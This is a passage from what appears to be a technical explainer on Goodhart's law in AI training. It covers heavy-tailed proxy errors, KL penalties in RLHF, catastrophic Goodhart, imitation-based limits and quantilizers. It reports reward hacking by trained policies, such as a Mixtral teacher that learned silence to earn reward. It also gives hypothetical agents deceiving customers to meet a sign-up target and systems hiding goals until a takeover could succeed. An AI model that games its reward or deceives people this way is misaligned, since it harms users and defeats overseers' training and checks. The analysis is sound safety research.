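Combining several proxies can make the tail lighter, depending on how they are combined. Suppose three proxies each have the error from the first example, independently. Their average is off by about 33 roughly three times in a thousand, so the top 0.3% by average score are no better than random. Their median is badly wrong only when two proxies fail together, which happens about three times in a million, so the top 0.3% by median score have an average V of 0.999. El-Mhamdi and Hoang make the general point that an average is as heavy-tailed as its worst component, and that robust statistics offers better ways to combine measurements. Proxies that share a weakness don't give this protection.

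Thomas and Kwa apply these results to using AI systems to write research on AI safety. V is the true quality of a proposal, and X is the error in a human's rating of it. Selecting hard for high ratings finds good proposals if the errors are light-tailed, but if they are much heavier-tailed than V, the top-rated proposals are no better than random ones. The distinction between light and heavy tails also matters when developers train with a KL penalty instead of selecting. Kwa and colleagues' measurements of two language-model reward models mostly suggest light tails.

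### Errors that depend on V

All of these results assume that X is independent of V, which Thomas and Kwa say fails in practice. Ambitious plans tend to have larger effects, good or bad, and are also harder to judge, so both V and X vary more for them. Dependence can also help. A computer can easily check a formal proof, for example, so some excellent work is the easiest to score correctly. A commenter on the post makes the more basic objection that the usual worry is extremal Goodhart, which doesn't behave like independent noise. For example, smiling faces are usually a sign of happy people, but not in a world with more imitation faces than people.

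Hard selection on a proxy can fail even when the error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of V. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which V is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The error is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 2 for options with V between −1 and 1, and zero for all others. An option outside that range scores 10 or more only if its V is at least 10, which happens less than once in 10^23 draws. An option inside the range needs an error of about 9 or more, which happens a few times in a million. Almost all options above a high threshold therefore have V between −1 and 1. As the threshold rises, their average V approaches 1, not 0 as Kwa and colleagues print, because options with V near 1 pass far more often than the others.

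Adrien Majka and El-Mhamdi, in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, work out the case where V and X are jointly normal with an average of zero. When the threshold t is high, average V is approximately

t × (Var(V) + Cov(V, X)) ÷ (Var(V) + Var(X) + 2Cov(V, X)).

Var is the variance, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive if V and X tend to rise together and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises. The denominator, the variance of U, is positive, so the sign of Var(V) + Cov(V, X) decides whether selection helps.

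| Var(V) | Var(X) | Cov(V, X) | Change in V per point of threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.25 | −0.4 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 4 | −1 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | −1.5 | −0.25 |

In the second row, V rises faster than the score because the proxy understates the best options. In the last row, the proxy understates them so much that bad options score higher, and harder selection lowers V without limit.

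Majka and El-Mhamdi state the result for the case where V varies more than X. That condition is sufficient because it makes Var(V) + Cov(V, X) positive, but it isn't necessary, as the third row shows. The sum is the covariance between V and U. So when V and X are jointly normal, hard selection raises V exactly when U and V are positively correlated before selection, and testing ordinary options is enough to check this.

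With heavy tails, such a test can mislead. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct an example where V is exponential with an average of 1 and a minimum of 0, and where low-V options are much more likely to have large errors. In one version, the error exceeds x with probability e^(−V(x³ − 1)) for any x above 1. An option with V = 1 practically never has an error above 10, but an option with V = 0.001 has one 37% of the time. Across all options, the error exceeds x with probability 1/x³, an ordinary power law, and the correlation between U and V is 0.65. Yet among options that score above 100, the average V is about one millionth. In a version with a thicker tail, 1/x² instead of 1/x³, that average is about one ten-thousandth. In this example, a lighter tail makes V fall faster, the reverse of what one might expect from the independent case.

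V can even fall without limit. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* describes an evaluator who is right on average about every option but whose errors grow as options get worse. The evaluator might score an option with V = −10 at 1,000 or −1,020 with equal probability. Selection keeps the overrated options, so the options that pass get worse as the threshold rises. The construction works for any V with a finite average and no lower limit.

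In that example, the error varies more for worse options, which a careful test could detect. El-Mhamdi and Hoang build a case where the error has the same average, zero, and the same variance at every level of V, and only the thickness of its tail differs. V is at most 0 and averages −1. The chance of an error above x falls as 1/x⁴ when V is 0, as 1/x^3.1 when V is −9, and almost as slowly as 1/x³ when V is extremely low. Options with V near −9 are about 8,000 times rarer than options with V near 0, but because their error has a thicker tail, they outnumber those options among the ones selected once the threshold is high enough. At still higher thresholds, even worse options outnumber them, so the average V of the selected options falls without limit as the threshold rises.

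They also simulate a recommender whose users' tastes drift towards whatever they have recently seen. The proxy estimates users' satisfaction but underestimates how quickly their tastes drift. Over 100,000 candidate algorithms, the correlation between the proxy and V is 0.8. The algorithm with the highest proxy score, 61,099, has a V of only 986, while the highest V is 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't present this as compelling evidence. The satisfaction formula contributes to the extreme values, since a perfect match in a single round can be worth 100,000 points. They are more broadly concerned that feedback between an algorithm and its users can produce power-law errors that tests on fixed data never reveal.

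### Two meanings of "strong"

The two papers define the strong and weak versions of Goodhart's law differently. El-Mhamdi and Hoang use the correlation between score and V among the top options, which is negative in the strong version and roughly zero in the weak one. Majka and El-Mhamdi call the law strong if V goes to its lowest possible value and weak if V stays below some level short of its highest. They add a benign form, in which the correlation goes to zero but V still reaches its highest value or rises without limit.

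| Case | El-Mhamdi and Hoang | Majka and El-Mhamdi |
|---|---|---|
| V and X normal and independent | Weak | Benign |
| V from 0 to 1, independent exponential error | Weak | Weak |
| V from 0 to 1, independent power-law error | Strong | Weak |
| Low V makes large errors likelier, so V goes to 0 | Strong | Strong |

In the benign case, the correlation between score and V falls among the selected options only because their scores bunch just above the threshold, and the small differences between them carry little information about V. Raising the threshold still raises V.

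### Omission as a dependent error

Leaving an attribute out of the proxy also creates an error. Let I be the part of V that the proxy includes and O the part it omits, so that V = I + O. Then U = I and X = −O, as with X = −y in the two-attribute example. This error can't be independent of V unless O never varies or the included part happens to offset it, since a higher O normally means both a higher V and a lower X. Theorems 5 and 6 therefore don't apply, but the formula for the normal case does, and it simplifies to

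change in V per point of threshold = 1 + Cov(I, O) ÷ Var(I).

If the omitted part O varies independently of the included part I, their covariance is zero and V rises by a full point for each point of score. The omission does no harm, because selection leaves O at its average. If the two parts tend to rise together, V rises by more than a point. If O usually falls by half a point for each point of I, V rises by half a point. If O usually falls by 1.5 points, V falls by half a point.

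Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's resource constraint creates a loss of this kind, but its size varies. In the two-attribute example, once the whole budget is in use, adding a unit of x reduces y by about 0.7 units when x is 3 and by about 11 when x is 4.2. In an ordinary pool of states, many don't use the whole budget, and x and y may vary independently or even rise together. Omitting y would then look harmless in measurements on that pool, because raising x starts to reduce y only near the edge of the budget.

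El-Mhamdi and Hoang point out that if the proxy U never gives extremely high scores, an extremely large error X can come only from an extremely low V. The upper tail of X is then as thick as the lower tail of V, so much depends on whether disasters are more extreme than successes. They call this speculative, because X and V are then unlikely to be independent.

An omission can do harm even when the error has a light tail. If y can't fall below −10, the error −y can't exceed 10, and a bounded error has the lightest possible tail. If such an error were independent of a bounded V, the highest scores would require the highest V, and selecting hard enough would find it. In the two-attribute example, the error is not independent of V, and the system that maximizes x ends with a V of −5.68, although the highest possible V is 6.64.

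## Does a KL penalty keep a slightly wrong reward harmless?

Selection with a threshold does not account for how unusual the winning options are, whereas the KL term in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) penalizes unusual behaviour. The objective is E_π[U] − β × KL(π ‖ π₀), where π is the policy in training, π₀ is the base policy, and β is the penalty per nat of divergence.

The KL penalty keeps the policy near the text the reward model was trained on. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that language quality is also known to be reasonable there. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) write in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* that training without the penalty can produce degenerate text and collapse onto a few kinds of response. Kwa and colleagues see the penalty's main purpose as limiting the damage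 from reward errors, and they study whether it does.

Developers can fix β or the amount of divergence. Lambert explains in *Lecture 10* of a course on training language models that the first RLHF work on language models chose a target divergence and let a controller adjust β. Whenever the divergence was at least 20% above the target, β rose by 2%. Most developers now use a small fixed β or, in many recent recipes, no penalty.

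### The best policy under the penalty

At the best policy, moving a little probability from one response to another can't improve the objective. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives from this that U(y) − β × ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) has the same value for every response y. Rearranging gives the Boltzmann optimizer with k = 1/β:

π(y) = π₀(y) × e^(U(y)/β) ÷ Z,

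where Z makes the probabilities sum to one.

Suppose the base policy gives an ordinary answer 99% of the time and an odd one 1% of the time, with rewards of 0 and 1 respectively, and β is 0.5. The odd answer's weight is 0.01 × e², or 0.074, so its new probability is 0.074 ÷ (0.99 + 0.074), or 6.9%. For both answers, the reward minus β times the log of the ratio of new to old probability is then 0.03, so no further shift in probability would raise the penalized reward.

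*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the formula as Bayes' rule, with the base policy as the prior belief about which response is good and e^(U/β) as the evidence. Under this interpretation, a wrong reward is false evidence, and a small β gives that evidence more weight.

Because U = V + X, the factor e^(U/β) equals e^(V/β) × e^(X/β). *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) similarly splits a reward into true acceptability and a spurious part. Its appendix gives a small example in which training lowers the share of acceptable responses even though the reward looked predictive beforehand.

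### A large reward for almost no divergence

Theorem 1 of Kwa and colleagues concerns a reward that is heavy-tailed under the base policy and has a finite mean. Another distribution then exists whose mean is as high as anyone likes and whose KL divergence from the original is as small as anyone likes. The proof constructs one:

1. Pick a threshold t and a smaller number c.
2. Multiply the probability of every reward above t by the same factor, chosen so that together they have probability c/t.
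3. Multiply the probability of every other reward by a common factor, so that everything still sums to one.

Rewards above t now occur with probability c/t, so they add at least about c to the mean. The divergence has two terms, because the probability ratio takes only two values. The term for rewards up to t tends to zero as t grows. The term for rewards above t is at most (c/t) × ln(1/P(U > t)), which also tends to zero because, with a heavy tail, ln(1/P(U > t)) grows more slowly than t.

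Suppose c is 10 and the reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³ for every t above 1. The mean reward is then 1.5, and rewards above t average 1.5t, so the construction adds about 15 to the mean.

| Threshold t | Base chance of exceeding t | New chance | Rise in mean reward | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 10% | 14.9 | 1.06 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1% | 15.0 | 0.15 |
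| 10,000 | 1 in a trillion | 0.1% | 15.0 | 0.02 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10^18 | 0.001% | 15.0 | 0.0003 |

The gain can also be larger. With c = 1,000 and a threshold of one billion, the mean reward rises by 1,500 at a KL divergence of 0.00005 nats, so the penalty is almost zero at any ordinary β. The penalized objective therefore has no maximum when the reward is heavy-tailed, however large β is.

Theorem 2 covers light tails, where a limited divergence allows only a limited rise in the mean, and the rise goes to zero as the divergence does. For a normal reward with standard deviation 1, raising the mean by m requires at least m²/2 nats. The 0.0003 nats that raised the mean by 15 points in the table can raise it by at most about 0.02 here, and a 15-point rise requires at least 112.5 nats. For an exponential reward with mean 1, a 15-point rise requires at least 12.2 nats.

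A tail much thinner than a power law can still be heavy enough for Theorem 1. If the reward exceeds t with probability e^(−√t), raising the average reward by ten points through outputs that score above one million takes only 0.01 nats of KL divergence. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) finds the same weakness in selection from a finite pool. The paper's system draws n rewards, takes the best one with a probability proportional to 1/ln(n), and otherwise takes one at random. With the e^(−√t) tail and a probability of exactly 1/ln(n), a pool of a million raises the average reward from 2 to about 17, and a pool of a trillion raises it to about 31. The KL measure of how much the choice depends on the rewards is 0.74 nats in the smaller pool and 0.84 in the larger one. As the pool grows, this measure never exceeds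 1 nat, but the average reward grows without limit.

### From rewards to language models

Theorem 1 is about distributions of rewards, but a language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Kwa and colleagues extend the result to language models in Theorem 3, relying on two features of RLHF. Choosing a token always appends exactly that token to the text, and the reward depends only on the finished text.

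The new policy comes from multiplying the original policy's probability of each response by one factor if the response scores above a threshold t and by another if it doesn't. It picks each token with the probability that the adjusted distribution over responses implies. Responses with the same reward keep their relative probabilities, so the KL divergence between the two policies' response distributions equals the KL divergence between their reward distributions.

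Suppose a response with a very high reward consists of two rare tokens, each with a probability of 0.001 given the text before it. The base policy produces this response once in a million times. To produce it 10% of the time, the new policy has to generate the first token 10.1% of the time and then the second 99.1% of the time. The change to the first token adds 0.37 nats of KL divergence. The change to the second adds 6.8 nats, but only in the 10.1% of responses that contain the first token, so it contributes 0.69 nats on average. The total is 1.06 nats, the figure for t = 100 in the table.

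The construction only works if the policy controls the whole text. In a conversation with a real user, the policy can't choose the user's replies. Kwa and colleagues leave such random environments to later work.

### What happens to true utility

Suppose V is light-tailed and the error X makes the proxy heavy-tailed. By Theorem 3, some policies have an enormous proxy reward and almost no divergence from the base policy. By Theorem 2, applied to V, these policies have almost the same V as the base policy. Corollary 1 combines these results into catastrophic Goodhart, where the proxy reward can go to infinity as the divergence goes to zero, while V approaches a value no higher than under the base policy.

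At a threshold of one million, the policy in the table behaves like the base policy in all but about one response in 100,000. If V is normal with standard deviation 1, its average under this policy is within 0.02 of its average under the base policy.

The average of V also stays close to its starting value only if V has a light lower tail. If terrible outcomes follow a power law, Theorem 1 applies to −V, and a KL divergence of 0.0003 nats is enough to lower the average of V by 15. So a small divergence doesn't rule out a large loss when the omitted part of the objective includes harms of unlimited size.

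If V and X are both heavy-tailed upwards, KL divergence determines almost nothing about how either ends up. Kwa and colleagues discussed this case in reply to a reader's question on *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a blog post that explains the results. They said that V and X could each end up finite or infinite, and that even infinite V with infinitely negative X is possible at arbitrarily low divergence. Any prediction therefore needs an assumption about how V and X vary together.

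### When the penalty works

Theorem 4 covers the favourable case. If V and X are independent and light-tailed and V has no upper limit, then V under the best penalized policy grows without limit as β goes to zero.

The best policy multiplies each response's probability by e^(V/β) × e^(X/β). When V and X are independent, the second factor changes the distribution of X but not that of V. V therefore has the same distribution as it would if developers had trained on V itself with the same β.

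Suppose V and X are normal with mean 0 and standard deviations 1 and 2, respectively. With β = 0.5, the average of V rises to 2 and the average of X to 8. Training on V alone would also have raised the average of V to 2.

Training on V would have needed much less divergence, though, at 2 nats instead of the 10 used with the proxy. If developers fix the divergence instead of β, the noise does reduce the gain in V. At 10 nats, training on the proxy raises V only to 2, while training on V would raise it to 4.5.

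The theorem needs stricter conditions than its formal statement gives. The surrounding text requires V and X to be independent, but the formal statement omits this. For V to keep growing as β shrinks, the tails of both V and X must also be lighter than every exponential, as a normal tail is. The formal statement requires only light tails, which by the usual definition include exponential ones. If X is exponential with mean 1, the best policy at β = 1.1 has an average error of 11. At β = 1 or below, the average of e^(X/β) is infinite and there is no best policy. For a normal V with standard deviation 1, reducing β can therefore raise V only to just under 1, the same ceiling that threshold selection has with this error.

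The printed proof also ends by treating the limit it is supposed to find as infinite. The factorization proves the result directly if the tail condition holds.

### How much rare harm a nat allows

Independence is the condition most likely to fail, because a reward model may overrate harmful responses in particular. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simple case in which good responses have V = 0, bad ones have V = −1, and the proxy gives the bad ones a small positive reward. If that reward is 0.5 and the base policy gives bad responses 0.1% of the time, the proxy's average error on the base policy's responses is only 0.0015.

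| Penalty β | Share of bad responses under the best policy | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.3% | 0.001 |
| 0.2 | 1.2% | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 13% | 0.5 |
| 0.05 | 96% | 6.4 |

The error never exceeds 1.5, so it has no heavy tail, yet V still falls from −0.001 to −0.96. A KL penalty can fail when the error is heavy-tailed, but also when the error is concentrated on rare bad behaviour.

In general, a behaviour with base probability p can rise to probability q if

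q × ln(q/p) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

is no more than the divergence available. The table shows the highest q for several budgets.

| Base probability | Highest probability with 0.1 nats | With 1 nat | With 10 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a thousand | 3.8% | 22% | 100% |
| 1 in a million | 1.2% | 9.5% | 76% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.7% | 5.9% | 52% |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.5% | 4.3% | 39% |

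With a KL divergence of one nat from the base policy, a behaviour that the base policy shows once in a billion responses can rise to about 6% of responses. If the behaviour starts out a thousand times rarer, it can still rise to 4.3%. A divergence of 21 nats is enough to make the one-in-a-billion behaviour certain. At 0.001 nats per token, the divergence reaches 21 nats after 21,000 tokens, which is within the length of a long agent task.

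These figures are upper bounds. The policy uses all of its allowed KL divergence on the harmful behaviour only if that raises the proxy reward more than any other use of the same divergence would.

When the proxy scores the harm correctly, the penalty prevents the best policy from eliminating it. The factor e^(U/β) is never zero, so the best policy keeps some probability on every response the base policy can give. Suppose the base policy gives a bad response 1% of the time, the proxy scores it one point lower than a good one, and β is 0.2. The best policy still gives the bad response 0.007% of the time, or about 68,000 times in a billion queries. Zhao and colleagues stress that even a one-in-a-million failure is a large risk when a system answers billions of queries. They train a second model to search for low-reward responses so that the main training can make those responses even less likely.

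### Bounded rewards

If a quantity lies in a range of width R, a policy with KL divergence d from the base policy can change its average by at most R × √(d/2). This is the bounded-range case of the standard bound √(2σ² × KL), whose selection form Zhang and colleagues credit to Russo and Zou. It holds for V, X and U without assuming independence, and it limits both increases and decreases.

If V lies between 0 and 1, a KL divergence of 0.02 nats can lower it by at most 0.1, and one of 0.5 nats by at most 0.5. At 2 nats the bound reaches 1, V's full range, so it guarantees nothing.

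The bound also shows how large β has to be to limit the loss in V. The best policy's extra reward must be at least as large as its penalty, so β × d is at most R × √(d/2), which means d is at most R²/(2β²). When U and V both have a range of 1, V can fall by at most 1/(2β), so guaranteeing a loss of at most 0.1 takes a β of at least 5. But U can't rise by more than 0.1 at that β either, so a penalty strong enough to guarantee safety in this way leaves little room for improvement.

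A language model's reward always has some maximum, but this helps only if the range is small. If rewards can reach one million, the formula allows a KL divergence of 0.0003 nats to raise the average reward by as much as 12,000.

Developers can limit the reward to a small range, and Kwa and colleagues list a bounded reward among the ways to prevent catastrophic Goodhart. In Atari games, researchers commonly clip each change in score to between −1 and 1. But clipping creates a new error when true utility has a heavy tail. Suppose a trading system earns 1 on 99% of days and loses 1,000 on the rest. The clipped reward averages 0.98 a day even though the system loses an average of 9.01 a day.

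### Whether training finds the bad policies

Theorems 1 and 3 prove that the bad policies exist, but not that training leads to them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the proxy reward and the divergence both grow during training, in which case V may grow too.

Training has to encounter a response before it can reinforce it directly. With the 1/t³ tail, the base policy produces a reward above 1,000 once in a billion responses and a reward above one million once in 10^18. Training can still approach an extreme reward gradually, by first reinforcing rewards above 10, which occur once in a thousand responses. A commenter on the blog post objected that if rare responses have rewards high enough to change the policy, they must have occurred during training, where someone could catch them as outliers. The authors agreed, and now say that telling such a policy from the base policy could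 be "difficult" rather than "impossible". They remain concerned about future training methods that people can't inspect so easily, or that generalize well enough for a system to exploit a reward it never received in training.

Kwa and colleagues expect catastrophic Goodhart to be more likely in some setups, including those where the reward term in the training objective saturates. This happens, for example, when developers pass the average reward through a sigmoid before subtracting the penalty. A heavy-tailed proxy can bring the saturated term close to its maximum with almost no divergence. After that, training can improve the objective almost only by reducing the penalty, which pulls the policy back toward the base policy and V back toward its value under that policy.

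Another is a cap on the divergence, or a controller that aims for a fixed amount. Theorem 2 then limits V but not the proxy. Kwa and colleagues imagine a policy with three settings: the true quality of its responses, how often it exploits the reward and how extreme the exploits are. Suppose it exploits the reward in 0.1% of responses and gains a million points each time, which adds 1,000 points to the average. To make the exploits more extreme without exceeding the cap, it has to exploit less often or give up some quality. Exploiting a tenth less often lowers the average by 100 points, while giving up a point of quality lowers it by only one, so the policy gives up quality first.

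They also note that successfully optimizing a heavy-tailed proxy always drives its score very high, and reaching such high scores may reduce V for other reasons, such as the resource limits in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model.

A KL penalty also doesn't always help when training goes wrong. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) compares runs with four penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1 and one with no penalty. The proxy was a language model that graded responses, and a stronger model served as the reference judge. All the policies hacked the reward to a similar degree, according to the stronger model's scores. This is one setup with one proxy, and the test doesn't show whether the proxy's errors had heavy tails.

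Many developers have stopped using the KL penalty. According to Lambert, the recipes for the agent model GLM-5 and for the Kimi models from K2 to K3 have none. Lambert's own group trained an agent to work in a computer terminal, found that a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and set β to 0. Lambert considers rewards that a program can verify, such as passing a test, much less prone to overoptimization than reward models. But if such a reward omits something people value, no KL penalty limits the damage in this training.

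### When the base policy only imitates

The guarantees so far rely on divergence from a base policy that people trust. In practice, the base policy is a model trained to predict what people write. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, show that a policy close to such a model isn't necessarily close to how those people would act.

Suppose people never take some harmful action, and a model that imitates them gives it a probability of 0.1%, since no finite amount of data rules it out. The model imitates them closely, with a KL divergence of only 0.001 nats measured from the people to the model. But one nat of optimization can raise the action's probability to 22%, as the table of rare harms shows. The optimized policy's divergence from the model is then one nat, while its divergence from the people is infinite because they give the action zero probability.

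Their main theorem concerns an idealized imitator that considers every computer program that could have produced the human behaviour so far. It uses the simplicity prior, so each extra bit of length halves a program's weight. For every program that describes how people act, there is a slightly longer one that makes the same predictions until a certain event first happens, then switches to a plan that nearly maximizes the proxy reward. Before the event occurs, the imitator has no evidence against the longer program that wouldn't also count against the shorter one. It must therefore keep giving the longer program some weight, which an optimizer can exploit when the event occurs.

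The resulting divergence, in bits, is at most the length of the added rule. That length includes a description of the event, a description of the reward, a number that the search for the plan needs, and a constant. If the length is 30 bits, the divergence is at most 21 nats over the system's whole lifetime. This bound doesn't depend on how long the plan lasts, but the plan's reward keeps accumulating, so a penalty with a fixed β eventually fails to outweigh it. The result also doesn't depend on how safely the people behaved.

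More training data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, so the safe amount of divergence increases extremely slowly with data. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

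This imitator can't be built exactly, and the theorem doesn't establish that a neural network makes the same mistake. Cohen and colleagues therefore tested part of the argument on Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model. One copy played a student, and the policy in training played a teacher who received reward when the student's replies sounded positive. The base policy was also Mixtral. With an ordinary fixed KL penalty, the reward far outweighed the penalty once the policy found a high-reward strategy, and a penalty large enough to prevent this stopped the policy from learning anything. They then capped the policy's KL divergence from the base policy at 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation.

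The teacher learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns half of the maximum reward, and the student tends to stay silent when the teacher does. The policy used most of its KL budget at the start to establish this pattern, and continuing it added almost no KL. With 20 nats, the policy also switched from double to single line spacing, which made room for more rewards. GPT-3.5, comparing transcripts, preferred the untrained model's teaching to the 10-nat policy's 85% of the time and to the 20-nat policy's 89% of the time.

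A policy that always does something the base model does with probability p can have a KL divergence of ln(1/p) nats from the base model, so 10 nats correspond to a behaviour that the base model shows about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that real teachers fall silent that often. In longer conversations, with the same total KL limit and so fewer nats per token, silence was about as frequent under the 10-nat limit and more frequent under the 20-nat limit. They advise developers to monitor total divergence instead of divergence per token. The experiment confirms that an optimizer can, with little KL divergence, redirect an imitator into simple behaviour that people wouldn't show. The theorem also assumes that plans which maximize reward are simple, which the experiment doesn't confirm.

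Their proposed remedy is a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible hypothesis assigns it and uses the leftover probability to ask a person for help. Suppose three hypotheses about people give a harmful action probabilities of 0, 1% and 20%, and the normal action the rest. The pessimistic imitator gives the harmful action 0 and the normal one 80%, and asks for help 20% of the time. As long as the true description of the people is among the plausible hypotheses, no action is more likely under this imitator than under the people themselves, so a policy within b nats of the imitator is also within b nats of the people. Nobody knows how to compute such an imitator at scale, and it may always need people on hand, though Cohen and colleagues cite a proof that it needs less help over time.

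In a LessWrong discussion of the paper *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one commenter objects that the approach works only until someone wants an AI to do what people can't. Another replies that anyone who can extend past rewards to a new situation can probably extend normal behaviour to it too. The first reply to this is that rewards extend further, since a person can sensibly reward a cure for malaria without recognizing every step towards it as something a person might do. Cohen and colleagues concede that staying near human behaviour could limit a superhuman system. A further comment suggests applying the penalty at several scales, so that both each token and a summary of the whole conversation have to look normal. A teacher who never speaks might fail that test, but nobody in the discussion had tried it.

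### Goals that come later

The penalty limits how far training moves the policy's responses. A comment under the LessWrong post *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base* suggests that it mostly keeps the text natural from sentence to sentence and does little to restrain long-term plans, so a model can write "long beautiful paragraphs" whose natural conclusion is to hack the reward.

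A KL penalty also does not limit the goals that the finished system pursues later. Suppose a company instructs a trained agent to maximize sign-ups. The base policy would also have written plans for that goal if asked, so an agent that follows the instruction may have diverged very little from the base policy in training. The instruction is a subset proxy, and the KL penalty does not stop a capable agent from sacrificing what the instruction omits.

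Catastrophic Goodhart also differs from the case where a system hides a goal of its own and waits for a chance to act on it. Kwa and colleagues point out that the rare extreme actions in catastrophic Goodhart require neither a hidden goal nor awareness of the situation, and that their frequency doesn't depend on when a takeover would succeed. A low divergence is no evidence against a hidden goal, because a system that matches the base policy on every training prompt has a divergence of zero, even if it would act differently on other prompts.

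## Does optimizing less, or under a different penalty, keep a wrong goal harmless?

A KL penalty limits how much a policy's behaviour changes overall, but the policy can concentrate that change on one rare behaviour and make it common. Developers could instead have a system stop before it reaches the highest proxy score, or use a constraint that is more sensitive to rare behaviour. Each method requires some knowledge in advance and limits what a capable system can achieve.

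### Stopping short of the maximum

In the two-attribute example, the intended objective is V = x + y, the proxy is U = x, and the budget 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20 keeps x below about 4.32. If the system stops when x is d below that limit, x uses 20 × 2^(−d) of the budget and leaves 20 × (1 − 2^(−d)) for y. When d is small, the amount left is about 13.9d, so y can be at most about log₂(13.9d).

| Shortfall d | Final x (the proxy U) | Highest possible y | V |
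|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 |
| 0.5 | 3.82 | 2.55 | 6.37 |
| 0.1 | 4.22 | 0.42 | 4.64 |
| 0.01 | 4.31 | −2.86 | 1.46 |
| 0.001 | 4.32 | −6.17 | −1.85 |
| 0.0001 | 4.32 | −9.49 | −5.17 |

Each time the shortfall shrinks to a tenth, y has to fall by another 3.3 points, for a smaller and smaller gain in x.

Stopping early therefore avoids nearly all the harm if the system lowers y no more than it must, but nothing in its goal ensures this. A satisficer accepts any outcome that meets some threshold instead of looking for the best one. If the threshold is x = 4, it accepts (4, 2) and (4, −100) equally. If it sets x to 4 and picks y uniformly at random between −100 and 2, V averages −45.

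A modest target can also lead to extreme acts. Suppose a company wants 1,000 sign-ups. Honest advertising reaches the target 97% of the time, and deceiving customers reaches it 99.9% of the time. An agent that maximizes its chance of reaching the target will deceive them. An agent that accepts any plan with at least a 95% chance has no reason to prefer the honest one. Another objection, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) discusses, is that a satisficer might build a maximizer, because handing the task to a maximizer is a very effective way to clear a threshold. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit that studies AI safety.)

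### Quantilizers

MIRI's post introduces a paper by Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow there, who proposed a version of satisficing that uses ordinary behaviour as a reference. A quantilizer works as follows:

1. Take a base policy, which gives each possible action a probability. MIRI's example is a set of actions weighted by how likely a person is to perform them.
2. Rank the actions by expected proxy score.
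3. Keep the best-scoring actions that together make up a fraction q of the base policy's probability.
4. Choose among them at random, keeping their relative probabilities from the base policy.

| Action | Proxy score U | Base policy | Quantilizer with q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1% | 10% |
| B | 8 | 4% | 40% |
| C | 6 | 15% | 50% |
| D | 3 | 80% | 0% |

Actions A and B together have a base probability of 5%, so the quantilizer takes the other 5% from C. The average proxy score rises from 3.72 to 7.2. A maximizer would always choose A and score 10.

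Suppose V = U − h, where h ≥ 0 is a harm that the proxy U omits. A quantilizer makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as the base policy does. Expected harm is the sum over actions of each action's probability times its h, so the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times the base policy's. This holds for any such h, however large the gap between U and V.

Suppose that action A does a hidden harm of either 10 or 100.

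| Policy | Average U | Average V if A's harm is 10 | Average V if A's harm is 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 3.72 | 3.62 | 2.72 |
| Quantilizer with q = 0.1 | 7.20 | 6.20 | −2.80 |
| Maximizer | 10.00 | 0.00 | −90.00 |

The quantilizer does far less damage than the maximizer in both cases, but in the last column it does worse than the base policy. Quantilizing is sure to help only if the gain in U is larger than (1/q − 1) times the base policy's expected harm. Here the gain is 3.48, which is more than 9 × 0.1 in the first case but less than 9 × 1 in the second. Developers therefore need to know roughly how much harm the base policy does in order to choose q.

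Carey (2019) explains in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that Taylor also proved no other method gives a better guarantee of this kind. If a policy makes some action more than 1/q times as likely as the base policy does, all the base policy's harm could come from that action, and the bound would fail. If a policy takes an action the base policy never takes, there is no bound on its harm. Among policies that stay within the 1/q limit, the quantilizer has the highest proxy score.

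### The cap compared with a KL limit

A quantilizer with q = 0.01 makes any behaviour at most 100 times as likely as it is under the base policy, so its KL divergence from that policy is at most ln(100), or 4.6 nats. If the base policy does something harmful once in a billion times, the quantilizer does it at most once in ten million times. Another policy within the same KL limit could do it about 25% of the time, because KL divergence is an average over behaviours and doesn't limit the increase for each one.

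Developers can get the same cap by drawing 100 responses from the base policy and keeping the one with the highest score. A response must be among the draws to be kept, and it is at most 100 times as likely to appear in 100 draws as in one.

The cap applies to rare good actions too. Suppose the base policy proposes a cure for a disease once in a billion attempts. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer proposes it at most once in ten million attempts. Finding it reliably requires a q of about one in a billion, which raises the bound on harm to a billion times the base policy's expected harm.

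The guarantee also depends on the base policy being safe. If a model that imitates people takes some harmful action 0.1% of the time, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 based on that model can take it 10% of the time. MIRI gives the same reason for hoping that a quantilizer won't hand its task to a maximizer. It will rarely do so if such delegation is very unlikely under the base policy.

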